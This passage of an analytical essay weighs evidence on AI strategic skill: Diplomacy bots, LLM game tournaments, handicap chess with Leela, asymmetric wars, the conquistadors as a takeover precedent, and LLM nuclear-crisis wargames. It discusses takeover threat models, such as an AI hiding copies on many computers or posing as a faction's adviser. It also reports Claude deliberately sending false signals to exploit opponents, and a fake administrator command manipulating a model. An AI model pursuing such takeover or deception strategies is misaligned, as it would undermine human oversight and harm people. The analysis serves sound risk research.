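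Communication is correlated with success among human players. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used an LLM to classify messages from human games. Players gained more supply centres in years when they discussed specific moves (a correlation of 0.24) or built rapport (0.20). Eventual winners also negotiated more than losers who held the same number of supply centres. These are only correlations, and good players may simply write more. Still, Cicero seems to have won mainly by choosing better moves, as chess programs do. That skill carried over to a game with seven players and alliances, but Cicero provides little evidence that AI was also better at bargaining.

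### Tournaments between language models

Researchers have also tested general-purpose LLMs on repeated games, Diplomacy and the computer game Civilization.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting always scores more, but in repeated rounds the other player can retaliate.

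Whether cooperation scores more than defection depends on how long the match is likely to last. Suppose the opponent cooperates until you defect, then defects for good. If each round has a 10% chance of being the last, a match lasts ten rounds on average, and steady cooperation scores about 30 points. Defecting from the start scores 5 points and then 1 per round, or about 14. If each round has a 75% chance of being the last, the average match lasts 1.33 rounds, and cooperation scores 4 points against 5.33 for defection.

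Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments in which LLMs made 31,949 decisions. In most of them, the models played against ten fixed strategies, and successful players multiplied and replaced unsuccessful ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of its moves when the game had a 10% chance of ending after each round, but in only 2% when the chance was 75%. In the 75% tournament, Gemini grew from two of the 24 players to 16, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time and was soon eliminated.

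Gemini's change of behaviour is what the theory recommends, but that theory is standard textbook material. The researchers varied the opponents and the length of matches to make memorised answers less useful, though a model could still have learned the general lesson from its training text. They also ran each condition only once. In the longest matches with the same two models, the most successful player was a simple program that guessed which of four strategies its opponent was using.

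Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025, *Democratizing Diplomacy*) had each of 13 models play France in 20 games of Diplomacy against six copies of a small model, with players able to exchange messages. Larger models generally did better, although 6% to 14% of the models' orders were invalid. The instructions also had a large effect. When the researchers told the small model to attack instead of holding its positions, its wins as France rose from three games in ten to nine in ten.

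Duffy and colleagues also tested persuasion, starting from a position in which every other country regarded Turkey as an enemy. Lies and apologies won over the small model playing the other countries more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command worked about as often as the best of these tactics, but changed attitudes more than twice as much. A government that let an LLM negotiate for it would have to worry about such messages, which a human diplomat would be unlikely to obey.

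The deepest of these games is Civilization V, in which players build an empire over hundreds of turns and can win through conquest, science, culture or diplomacy. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng et al., April 2026) reports on 307 games with eight players each. The LLMs chose which kind of victory to pursue, what to research and how to treat other players, while the game's built-in AI moved the units. No LLM consistently beat the built-in AI's own choice of strategy. The best LLM, Kimi K2.5, tied with the built-in AI, with an Elo rating of 1503 against 1500.

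A player that chose its technologies and policies at random was rated 1339. By the Elo formula, it would score 28% against the built-in AI, so much of the result depended on the moves of units, which the LLMs didn't control. The test is therefore a weak measure of their strategies. When a weaker model summarised the state of the game for the LLMs, Kimi gained 67 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 99. The LLMs changed their main goal only about two to six times per game, mostly after their chances had already fallen, while the built-in AI changed its goal about 20 times.

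These three experiments show that general-purpose models can play long games with several sides without special training, and that in 2025 and early 2026 they were far less dominant than Stockfish is in chess. None of the experiments included human players, so they can't show whether LLMs are better strategists than people. The models tested were also well behind the best available in late 2026.

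### How close this is to real diplomacy

The game Diplomacy captures several important features of relations between states: promises aren't binding, negotiations are private, and a weak player can survive by being useful to a strong one. Skill at choosing allies and timing an attack would help an AI in a short war or in a vote that depends on a coalition.

Diplomacy, as Cicero played it, did not much resemble the long relationships between diplomats. The league it played in hid players' names and its games lasted about two hours, so nobody carried a reputation from one game to the next. Cicero modelled how a message would affect the current turn, but not how it would affect later relations with the other player.

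Cicero also depended on an archive of about 125,000 human games. No comparable archive of great-power crises exists, and governments keep many of their messages secret. LLMs may partly make up for this because they learn from treaties, memoirs and histories, so they start out knowing many human conventions that DORA had no chance to learn. The risk that an AI would perfect a strategy no human partner understands is therefore smaller for LLMs than for programs that learn only by playing against themselves, though it could return if developers trained LLMs heavily on negotiations with their own copies.

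The biggest difference is in the payoffs. In Diplomacy, a supply centre counts the same whoever holds it, and everyone knows what everyone else wants. Even so, the scoring rule affects how people should play. Suppose three survivors agree to a draw with 16, 12 and 6 centres. Under one common rule, each gets 33% of the score. Under the sum-of-squares rule, they get about 59%, 33% and 8%. The weakest player therefore has a strong reason to accept the draw under the first rule, but good reason to risk another war under the second. An AI trained on one rule could give that player bad advice under the other.

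Governments have no agreed rule for valuing outcomes. In ceasefire talks, a cabinet may still be arguing about how much territory to give up for peace. Its opponents don't know how that argument will end, and often the cabinet doesn't either. Much of a diplomat's work is finding out what each side would accept, or changing it, for instance by offering a leader a way to retreat without humiliation. An AI could become very good at this, but games like Diplomacy, where every supply centre counts equally towards victory, give it no practice and provide almost no evidence about whether it will.

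## Winning from a weaker position: chess handicaps and unequal wars

An AI competing with a state or a large firm might start with much less money, fewer allies and no legal authority. Handicap games, in which the stronger player gives "odds" by starting without one or more pieces, show how far skill can make up for a weaker starting position in chess.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal described playing the chess program Stockfish 14 at full strength, with various pieces removed from its side. The blogger is an amateur rated about 1100, and Stockfish is rated about 3549. By the Elo formula, a player that far behind should score about one point in 1.3 million games with equal pieces.

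Without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, it won about half. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal needed some 30 more games to win one. Without a knight, Stockfish won every game.

titotal's method was to avoid big mistakes and trade pieces at every opportunity. Players traditionally count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so each side normally starts with 39. Without its queen Stockfish has 30, which gives the human 30% more. If the players trade off all their knights and bishops, the count becomes 27 to 18, and the human has 50% more. Fewer pieces also leave Stockfish with fewer ways to set traps.

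By this count, a missing rook is a handicap only one point smaller than two missing bishops, yet titotal found it far harder to exploit. A rook starts in the corner and often does little until late in the game, so in the opening titotal was effectively playing Stockfish on equal terms. By the time the extra rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won most of the material back. Similarly, a government's reserves may be useless in a conflict that ends before it can mobilise them.

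The value of an extra piece also depends on who has it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will probably lose a piece by accident. By analogy, humanity's greater resources would protect it from an AI only as far as people could work together to use them competently.

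titotal was answering the argument that the details of a fight with a much smarter opponent don't matter, because the smarter side will win regardless. The experiment refutes this as a general rule. An amateur can beat Stockfish with the help of an extra queen, and there will always be some disadvantage that no amount of skill can overcome. titotal adds that a less intelligent AI under human control might therefore defeat a more intelligent one that has fewer resources. But the experiment is a poor guide to how large the disadvantage must be, because Stockfish's developers didn't design it to play without a queen.

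### How Leela plays from behind

Stockfish chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply, which is sensible when the sides are equal. But when Stockfish starts without a queen, every move loses against perfect play, so it has no good way to choose between a move that loses to any competent reply and one that loses only to a reply most people would miss. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this approach to playing randomly in rock-paper-scissors, which is safe but doesn't exploit a predictable opponent.

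Leela Chess Zero, a free program based on AlphaZero's method, has special versions that do try to exploit their opponents. In *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, Marcogio9 (2024) explains that the developers trained them on knight-odds games against a program that imitates strong human players. These versions avoid equal trades, sometimes by retreating a piece to a worse square. They also choose pawn formations that few people have experience with. Kaufman, who runs them on his home computers, uses titotal's arithmetic in reverse to justify avoiding trades. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), he points out that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4.

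Leela's search caused a problem at first. Like AlphaZero's, it devotes more and more of its tries to the opponent's best reply as it continues. Kaufman wrote in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that at a handicap, searching deeper "just convinces the engine that everything is hopeless", and it starts choosing moves that would last longest against Stockfish. The developers therefore limited Leela to about 800 positions per move when it played without a queen, far fewer than it had time to search.

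*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a better solution. In each position where the opponent is to move, the program searches normally for a small number of tries. After that, it keeps sampling the opponent's replies in the same proportions, even if some turn out to be terrible. It continues to search its own moves as deeply as it can, so in effect it looks for the best play against an opponent who searches less.

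Suppose Leela can either set a trap or play a quiet move worth −0.5 on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1. The trap is worth +0.6 to Leela if the opponent makes the natural reply, and −0.8 if the opponent finds the one correct reply. An ordinary search eventually finds the correct reply and values the trap at −0.8, so Leela plays the quiet move. If the search freezes when 80% of its tries have gone to the natural reply, it values the trap at 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0.32, so Leela sets the trap.

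Joshi tested both kinds of search without a queen against the same opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Extra computing power made the ordinary search worse beyond a certain point, but it kept improving the version that accounted for mistakes. Accounting for mistakes added about 150 rating points against people online. For an AI starting from a weak position outside chess, a good model of human mistakes might similarly matter more than longer calculation. LLMs have a great deal of human writing to learn such a model from.

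### How much thinking time protects people

In fast games, Leela now beats some of the world's best players despite starting with fewer pieces. Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost to it 8.5–0.5 at knight odds in January 2025, with three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. Hikaru Nakamura lost 14–2 under the same conditions. Kaufman reports that Nakamura expected to do much better with an extra rook, but he lost that match too, 9.5–4.5.

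Slower games are much closer. The day before Caruana's defeat, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin finished an eight-game match at knight odds and full tournament speed. He won two games, lost one and drew five, according to the score Blass (2025) quoted in the same forum discussion. Another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, played Leela at several speeds. He lost six and drew four of his ten fastest games, but won one and drew three of the four slower ones, according to the results Leela Chess Zero (2025) published.

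The best test of slow play was a tournament at a Jerusalem chess club on 29 November 2025, reported in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. Nineteen players competed in person, so the organisers could rule out cheating, and wins and draws earned prize money. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed, playing up to a dozen games at once on a single graphics card. Seventeen of the players, rated from 1900 to 2463, faced Leela at rook odds. Leela won 18 of these 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

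Leela scored 22 out of 31, or 71%, which corresponds to a lead of 155 points under the Elo formula. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, so its performance rating was 2321. Against the titled players alone, it was 2417. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that at this speed a player rated about 2400 (a typical international master) would break even at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 (a strong grandmaster) at knight odds. So a machine without a rook can roughly match a very good human who has two hours to think, but not the best players.

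Players had to be extremely accurate to win in Jerusalem. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97% on the chess site Lichess, which grades moves by comparing them with Stockfish's, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Leela usually reduced its deficit gradually until its opponent made a serious mistake that brought the game close, then won as the opponent made further small errors.

At rook odds in blitz, Leela's performance rating against grandmasters in the world's top 50 was 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. In a 60-move game, the blitz players had about five minutes each and the Jerusalem players about two hours, or 24 times as long. Leela's rating therefore dropped by roughly 130 points for each doubling of the human's thinking time. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because the Jerusalem figure may understate Leela's strength. Twelve of the 17 players at rook odds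 there were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often better than their ratings.

Outside chess too, an AI has good reason to choose fast contests, such as cyberattacks, over slow ones, such as treaty negotiations, and its opponents have good reason to build in delays.

*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes the largest recent test, a public challenge in March 2026. Leela gave up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights, and Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game blitz match. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, and Kaufman then gave the players an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, won by 20 to 14. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, even with this advantage.

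In the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz results prove nothing, because people make silly mistakes at that speed. Kaufman replied that titled players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that one can estimate Leela's strength in slow games by subtracting several hundred points from its blitz rating. The Jerusalem results support that estimate.

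The online figures may also overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning move on to a harder handicap, while those who keep losing stay at the same one. People also tend to copy Leela's fast pace, which makes them play worse. On the other hand, Leela learned from a model of human players in general, and a version that studied each opponent's past games might do better.

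Even Leela can lose if its handicap is large enough. A reader of that analysis who had played only about 15 ordinary games beat it when it started without its bishops and knights, after about nine failed attempts. The reader explained that Leela had so few possible moves that one could check that none of them did any harm. An opponent who only needs a draw can also do well. In July 2025, an amateur drew five of 14 blitz games at rook odds, some of them by locking the pawns together and moving pieces back and forth. If people only needed to stop an AI from gaining power, a stalemate might suit them well.

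Leela's results also depend on its opponents playing without help. Its starting position is lost against accurate play, so a player with an extra rook who copied Stockfish's moves would almost certainly win every game. That is why Kaufman refused to pay the prize to anyone suspected of using a program. Leela's wins show that superior skill can overcome a large disadvantage against unaided people, but it does so largely by provoking mistakes, and people with good AI advisers would make fewer of them.

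### How often the weaker side wins a war

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied wars between strong and weak sides over two centuries. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001), he argued that the best predictor of the result is how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's forces, usually in conventional battle. An indirect strategy, such as guerrilla warfare, aims to destroy the enemy's will to fight. A review of Arreguín-Toft's later book by the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces the figures for 1800 to 2003:

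| Strategies of the two sides | Number of wars | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind (both direct or both indirect) | 151 | 76.8% | 23.2% |
| Opposite kinds | 22 | 36.4% | 63.6% |

The weaker side won about 49 of 173 wars, or 28%. Its success rate was nearly three times as high when the two sides used different strategies as when they used the same one. Only 22 wars involved different strategies, so the true rate for such wars could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 80%, but even the low end is well above the 23% for wars with the same strategy.

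The explanation is that the two sides have different amounts at stake. The weaker side is often fighting for survival and will accept heavy losses, while the stronger side's public loses patience if the war drags on. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences notes that wars in which the two sides used opposite strategies also lasted significantly longer, which gave economic costs and political opposition time to build up. For example, Arreguín-Toft (2005) contrasted the Soviet Union's defeat in Afghanistan after a decade with the United States' victory there within a few months, but the Taliban fought on and retook the country in 2021.

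Guerrillas avoid pitched battles, and Leela avoids trades when it starts with fewer pieces, because equal losses leave the smaller side even more outnumbered. If 1,000 fighters face 5,000 and each side loses 500, the smaller force is then outnumbered nine to one instead of five to one.

These figures suggest that choosing a suitable strategy can make up for a large shortage of resources. They may also mean that better strategists could achieve much more, since in 151 of the 173 wars the weaker side fought in the same way as its opponent and usually lost. But some of those sides probably had no real choice. A small, flat country without forests may be unable to wage a guerrilla war, and the sides that did wage one may have had other advantages, such as weapons from a foreign ally.

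A weaker side that outlasts its opponent usually wins because the opponent withdraws. This strategy could help an AI whose goal was to keep operating, which might hide copies of itself on many computers until governments gave up looking for them. It would be much less useful to an AI trying to take control of a country, because the country's government has nowhere to withdraw to. Guerrillas can also live off the land, whereas an AI needs electricity and computers that people can switch off.

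### The conquistadors as a precedent

Conquest by a small force is rarer, but it has happened. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used three cases from the early sixteenth century to argue that an AI might not need overwhelming superiority to take over.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later he had conquered the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at what was supposed to be a peaceful meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, sometimes from opponents with more cannons.

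Kokotajlo attributes these conquests to better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have taken over Mexico. He thinks the Europeans' skill came mostly from experience. The Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for decades, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. None of the three conquerors had superhuman abilities, and all had to deal with rivals on their own side. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI with a modest advantage over its opponents might take over in favourable circumstances, perhaps by advising one human faction until it became the real ruler.

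Matthew Barnett replied that disease was the main cause. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which set off the civil war that he exploited. Barnett also pointed out that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs and Incas. Africans, unlike Native Americans, had immunity to European diseases.

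Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage and found important allies before smallpox struck. He argued that even if disease had killed 90% of the population, the conquistadors would still have beaten an opponent 1,000 times their size, rather than 10,000 times. Barnett thought this arithmetic was misleading because a society that loses most of its people also loses its leaders and its ability to organise, so it keeps much less than a tenth of its strength. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests may require "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

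Barnett's objection seems strong for Peru, where the epidemic came before the conquest, and weaker for Mexico. It doesn't apply to Afonso at all. But Afonso's case is weaker evidence, since he captured ports instead of whole empires and had better ships and more support from home.

Weapons are another possible explanation. In the discussion after a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* (Kokotajlo), one participant suggested that steel armour made the Spanish nearly invulnerable. Kokotajlo replied that many of them swapped it for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that plenty died in battle. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords. He agreed that armour had played a large part, but thought that tactics had too.

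Local allies are the most important complication. For the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. With those allies, his army was roughly comparable in size to the one it defeated. Another participant in the discussion noted that the peoples of the region were often hostile to one another and looked for allies of their own, so from their point of view the Spanish were joining a local war.

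Kokotajlo accepts this and builds it into his theory. He describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so a small force can grow. The conquistadors are therefore a better precedent for building a coalition than for defeating a larger enemy through superior planning. Winning at chess is little evidence that an AI can build coalitions, and Cicero, the best Diplomacy program tested against people, persuaded them less often than other humans did.

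Three famous successes also don't show how often such attempts work. Kokotajlo estimates that another half-dozen to a dozen expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or similar causes, and that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did too. He answers the charge of cherry-picking by noting that the Aztecs and Incas had the two largest empires in the Americas, and both fell. That is a fair reply, but both empires faced the same invaders with the same lack of immunity, so they are hardly independent cases.

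### Where chess is a poor guide

Chess handicaps probably understate what a clever actor could do in the real world with few resources. A chess game begins with both armies on the board and already at war. An AI could wait, earn money, acquire computers and make itself useful to powerful people before anyone regarded it as an opponent. One reader of titotal's experiment objected that a malevolent AI wouldn't announce itself while it was still weak, so people might never get to use their greater resources against it.

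In politics, opponents can also change sides, as captured pieces do in shogi but not in chess. An early success can then provide resources for the next one, as it did for Cortés. And chess players take turns, so Leela gains nothing by moving in one second if its opponent takes ten minutes. In a war, the faster side can act again before the slower one has responded.

In other ways, chess is easier for the weaker side than a real conflict would be. Leela has complete information about the board and the legal moves. An AI in a real conflict might not know which computers its opponents were monitoring, what other AI systems they had or whether a supposed ally was working for them. The difference in resources could also be far greater than a queen. titotal imagines all the world's armies fighting an AI that still depends on people for its electricity, and says that the AI would find it hard to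 use its intelligence to stop a missile flying towards its computers.

Practice may be the biggest difference. By December 2025, Leela's handicap versions had played over a million games online, and their developers had repeatedly adjusted them based on the results. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes an argument that an AI trying to escape human control would have little chance to practise against the measures meant to stop it. If it tried something and failed, people would probably notice and tighten security.

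## Simulated crises and wargames

Diplomacy players choose from a fixed list of orders and can see the score. A leader in a real crisis has to decide how far to go, from a protest note to an invasion, without knowing what the other side will tolerate. Researchers have begun to put LLMs in that position by having them run imaginary states.

Early results were worrying. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several LLMs tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared LLMs with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, summarises both studies in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) and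 objects that such experiments usually involve a single decision or very simple payoffs, so a model has no chance to build a reputation and exploit it.

### A nuclear crisis between language models

Payne, who had helped run the prisoner's dilemma tournaments between LLMs, designed a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

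Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and then made two choices. It announced what it intended to do (its signal) and selected what it would really do (its action), and the two didn't have to match. Both sides moved simultaneously. The actions came from a list of 30, adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, but the program gave each one a number. These are some of the rungs:

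| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| −5 | Symbolic concession |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 100 | All-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

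Whoever chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap. A lead of 5 points won the game outright; otherwise, the side ahead when time ran out won. Combat also wore down both sides' forces. Moves at nuclear levels carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that pushed them one to three rungs higher, and only the player who made the move knew it was an accident.

In nine of the games, the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were:

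| Model | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 (100%) | 2–4 (33%) | 8–4 (67%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 (0%) | 6–2 (75%) | 6–6 (50%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 (25%) | 3–5 (38%) | 4–8 (33%) |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 chose less escalatory moves even while it was losing ground, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate further. With a deadline, it waited and then escalated suddenly. The median of its highest move per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. In one 12-turn game, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier empty threats as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won by knockout.

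Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people rate highly. He thinks this training raised the threshold for escalation without ruling escalation out, though he can't confirm it without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. Whatever the cause, a ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have greatly overestimated its caution.

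Luck probably doesn't explain the reversal. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, and all six wins came in the eight games with deadlines. If the wins had fallen at random, that would happen only about 3% of the time. But the deadline games also used different stories, including one in which defeat meant the overthrow of the government, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story.

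### Deception without concessions

All three models often did not do what they had announced. Claude's actions matched its signals 72% of the time, GPT-5.2's 75% and Gemini's 50%. Claude's mismatches followed a pattern that Payne considers cunning. At low levels of the ladder, it did what it had announced 84% of the time, which built trust. Between 200 and 500, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than its signals, and its opponents never adjusted. Claude's written reasoning suggests that this was deliberate. *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's summary of the study, quotes a passage in which Claude wrote that its opponent expected restraint and that it could exploit this by escalating.

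It's less clear how much the false signals achieved. Payne writes in one appendix that signals let players communicate within a turn, but in another that a player saw the opponent's signal only on the following turn. If the second is right, a false signal couldn't mislead anyone about the current move, only about how to interpret later ones. The instructions also encouraged some of this behaviour by describing one of the two leaders as unpredictable and cunning. Gemini was partly playing its assigned role when it called its unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait". Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles.

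In 21 games, no model chose any of the ladder's eight options below zero, which ranged from a symbolic concession to complete surrender. The mildest move any model made, returning all forces to their starting positions, accounted for 6.9% of choices. Losing models sometimes fought less hard, but they never offered concessions, even under nuclear threat. After a move at 125 or above on the ladder, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

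Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they regard any concession as ruinous for their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules discouraged concessions. A concession was the lowest move available, so it gave away the most territory. The game also had no negotiated settlement that could make up for the loss, such as Kennedy's secret offer to remove American missiles from Turkey to end the Cuban missile crisis. The scenario descriptions also discouraged conceding. One stated that backing down would make the models' allies defect, and another that success required "decisive nuclear action".

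### What the 95% refers to

Accounts differ on what the study's widely reported 95% figure measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to threats in the headline, but then quotes Payne applying it to the use of tactical weapons. HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study* reported that at least one nuclear weapon was fired in 20 of the 21 matches.

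Payne's paper gives the figure of 95% for two different things. In 95% of the games, or 20 out of 21, both sides went at least as far as nuclear signalling, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Also in 95% of the games, at least one side made a move at 450 or above on the escalation scale, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. But that range includes the threats at 850 and 950, which don't involve firing a weapon. Payne mentions three strategic threats that apparently came before either side had used a nuclear weapon. The share of games in which a nuclear weapon exploded may therefore be somewhat below 95%, though Payne summarises it as "almost all".

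Full strategic nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents raised its chosen moves from 725 and 950 on the escalation scale. Claude never went beyond threatening cities.

No humans played these scenarios, although the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans "in the same scenarios". Payne compares the models with history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 and leaders expected real people to die if they used one. He suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Some research on people fits this idea. According to Alnajar's review of a 2026 essay collection edited by Hal Brands, Jacquelyn Schneider draws on experiments and wargames to argue that fear leads to pre-emptive attacks far less often than anger or overconfidence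 does.

### The critics and the rules of the game

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, who both study nuclear crises through wargames, think commentators drew the wrong lessons from Payne's results. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026), they argue that a wargame is a way to study human judgement under pressure, and that its main product is the reasoning players discuss afterwards. They therefore consider it a category error to replace the players with LLMs, because the results describe LLMs and are little guide to how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

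They also don't find the escalation surprising. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to end a nuclear war or live with defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. LLMs learn from these public statements, while officials express their doubts in private.

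Payne gives part of an answer in his paper. He agrees that simulations with LLMs can inform strategy only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning. He also points out that three models given the same briefing behaved very differently, so the Cold War setting can't have determined their choices. This difference is also evidence against attributing those choices to the training texts alone, because all three models were presumably trained on much of the same literature.

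The category error matters less for whether AI could out-plan people, since that question is about the models. Payne's scoring is a bigger problem because it measures planning poorly. A player who escalates one rung higher than the opponent every turn will usually gain territory every turn. When GPT-5.2 came from behind to beat Claude, the program transferred the territory because GPT-5.2 had made the higher move, not because Claude had decided to surrender it. Damage counted only through its effect on each side's forces, and civilian deaths did not lower the score. A president could therefore win this game by gaining a border province while several of their own cities were destroyed, which nobody would consider good strategy in a real war.

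### Simulations with people

Two studies from 2026 include human participants. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six LLMs, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, the same briefings and options that MBA students had received in four simulations run by American universities. The simulations covered the Middle East, US-Chinese rivalry over Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. A group of students played each country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political measure per round, from three to six options each. The wildfire simulation had one round and the others had two.

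In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, with Gemini and Claude matching them most often. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Picking at random from three to six options would give a match 17% to 33% of the time, so in that round the models predicted the students' choices hardly better than chance. Agreement was highest in the wildfire scenario, where the players mostly wanted the same thing, and lowest in the Arctic scenario.

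The models didn't look especially warlike in this setting. Both they and the students chose more severe measures in the second round, with the students somewhere in the middle of the range. The models justified their choices mainly by citing stability, cooperation and reducing risk. These results differ greatly from Payne's, although three of the six models come from the same companies as his.

Solopova and colleagues stress that agreement with people does not measure quality. A policy that differed from the students' choice may have been better or worse. One group's choice is also an unreliable standard, because another group might have chosen differently and MBA students are not experienced diplomats.

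The other study put an AI directly against professionals. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute gathered 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries to face a Russia played by an off-the-shelf model. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), the institute's report, identifies the model as ChatGPT 4.0. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform and its naval escort anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The attachés had 30 minutes each turn to agree on a response by majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn.

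The AI put the attachés under pressure. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. It also began underwater operations that Russia could deny. This showed strategic skill because it divided the opposing coalition between attachés who wanted to keep pushing and those who feared losing the argument in public.

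It also made mistakes that a competent Russian planner would not have made. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime convention that doesn't provide for one, as the Latvian attaché noticed during play. Participants felt that it kept up the pressure whatever NATO did, and reviewers often couldn't tell what final outcome it was working towards. Its orders took effect without the delays, corruption and breakdowns that hamper real armed forces.

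Four outside experts on Russia considered the AI too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or acted out of anger or wounded pride. That is a defect in an exercise meant to imitate the Kremlin, but a calmer Russia might well get more of what it wants. The game had no winner, and Wolfe reports how realistic the AI seemed but not whether it outplayed the attachés. The model was also well behind the best available at the time, so the result is weak evidence of what current systems could do.

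### Why behaviour is not the same as skill

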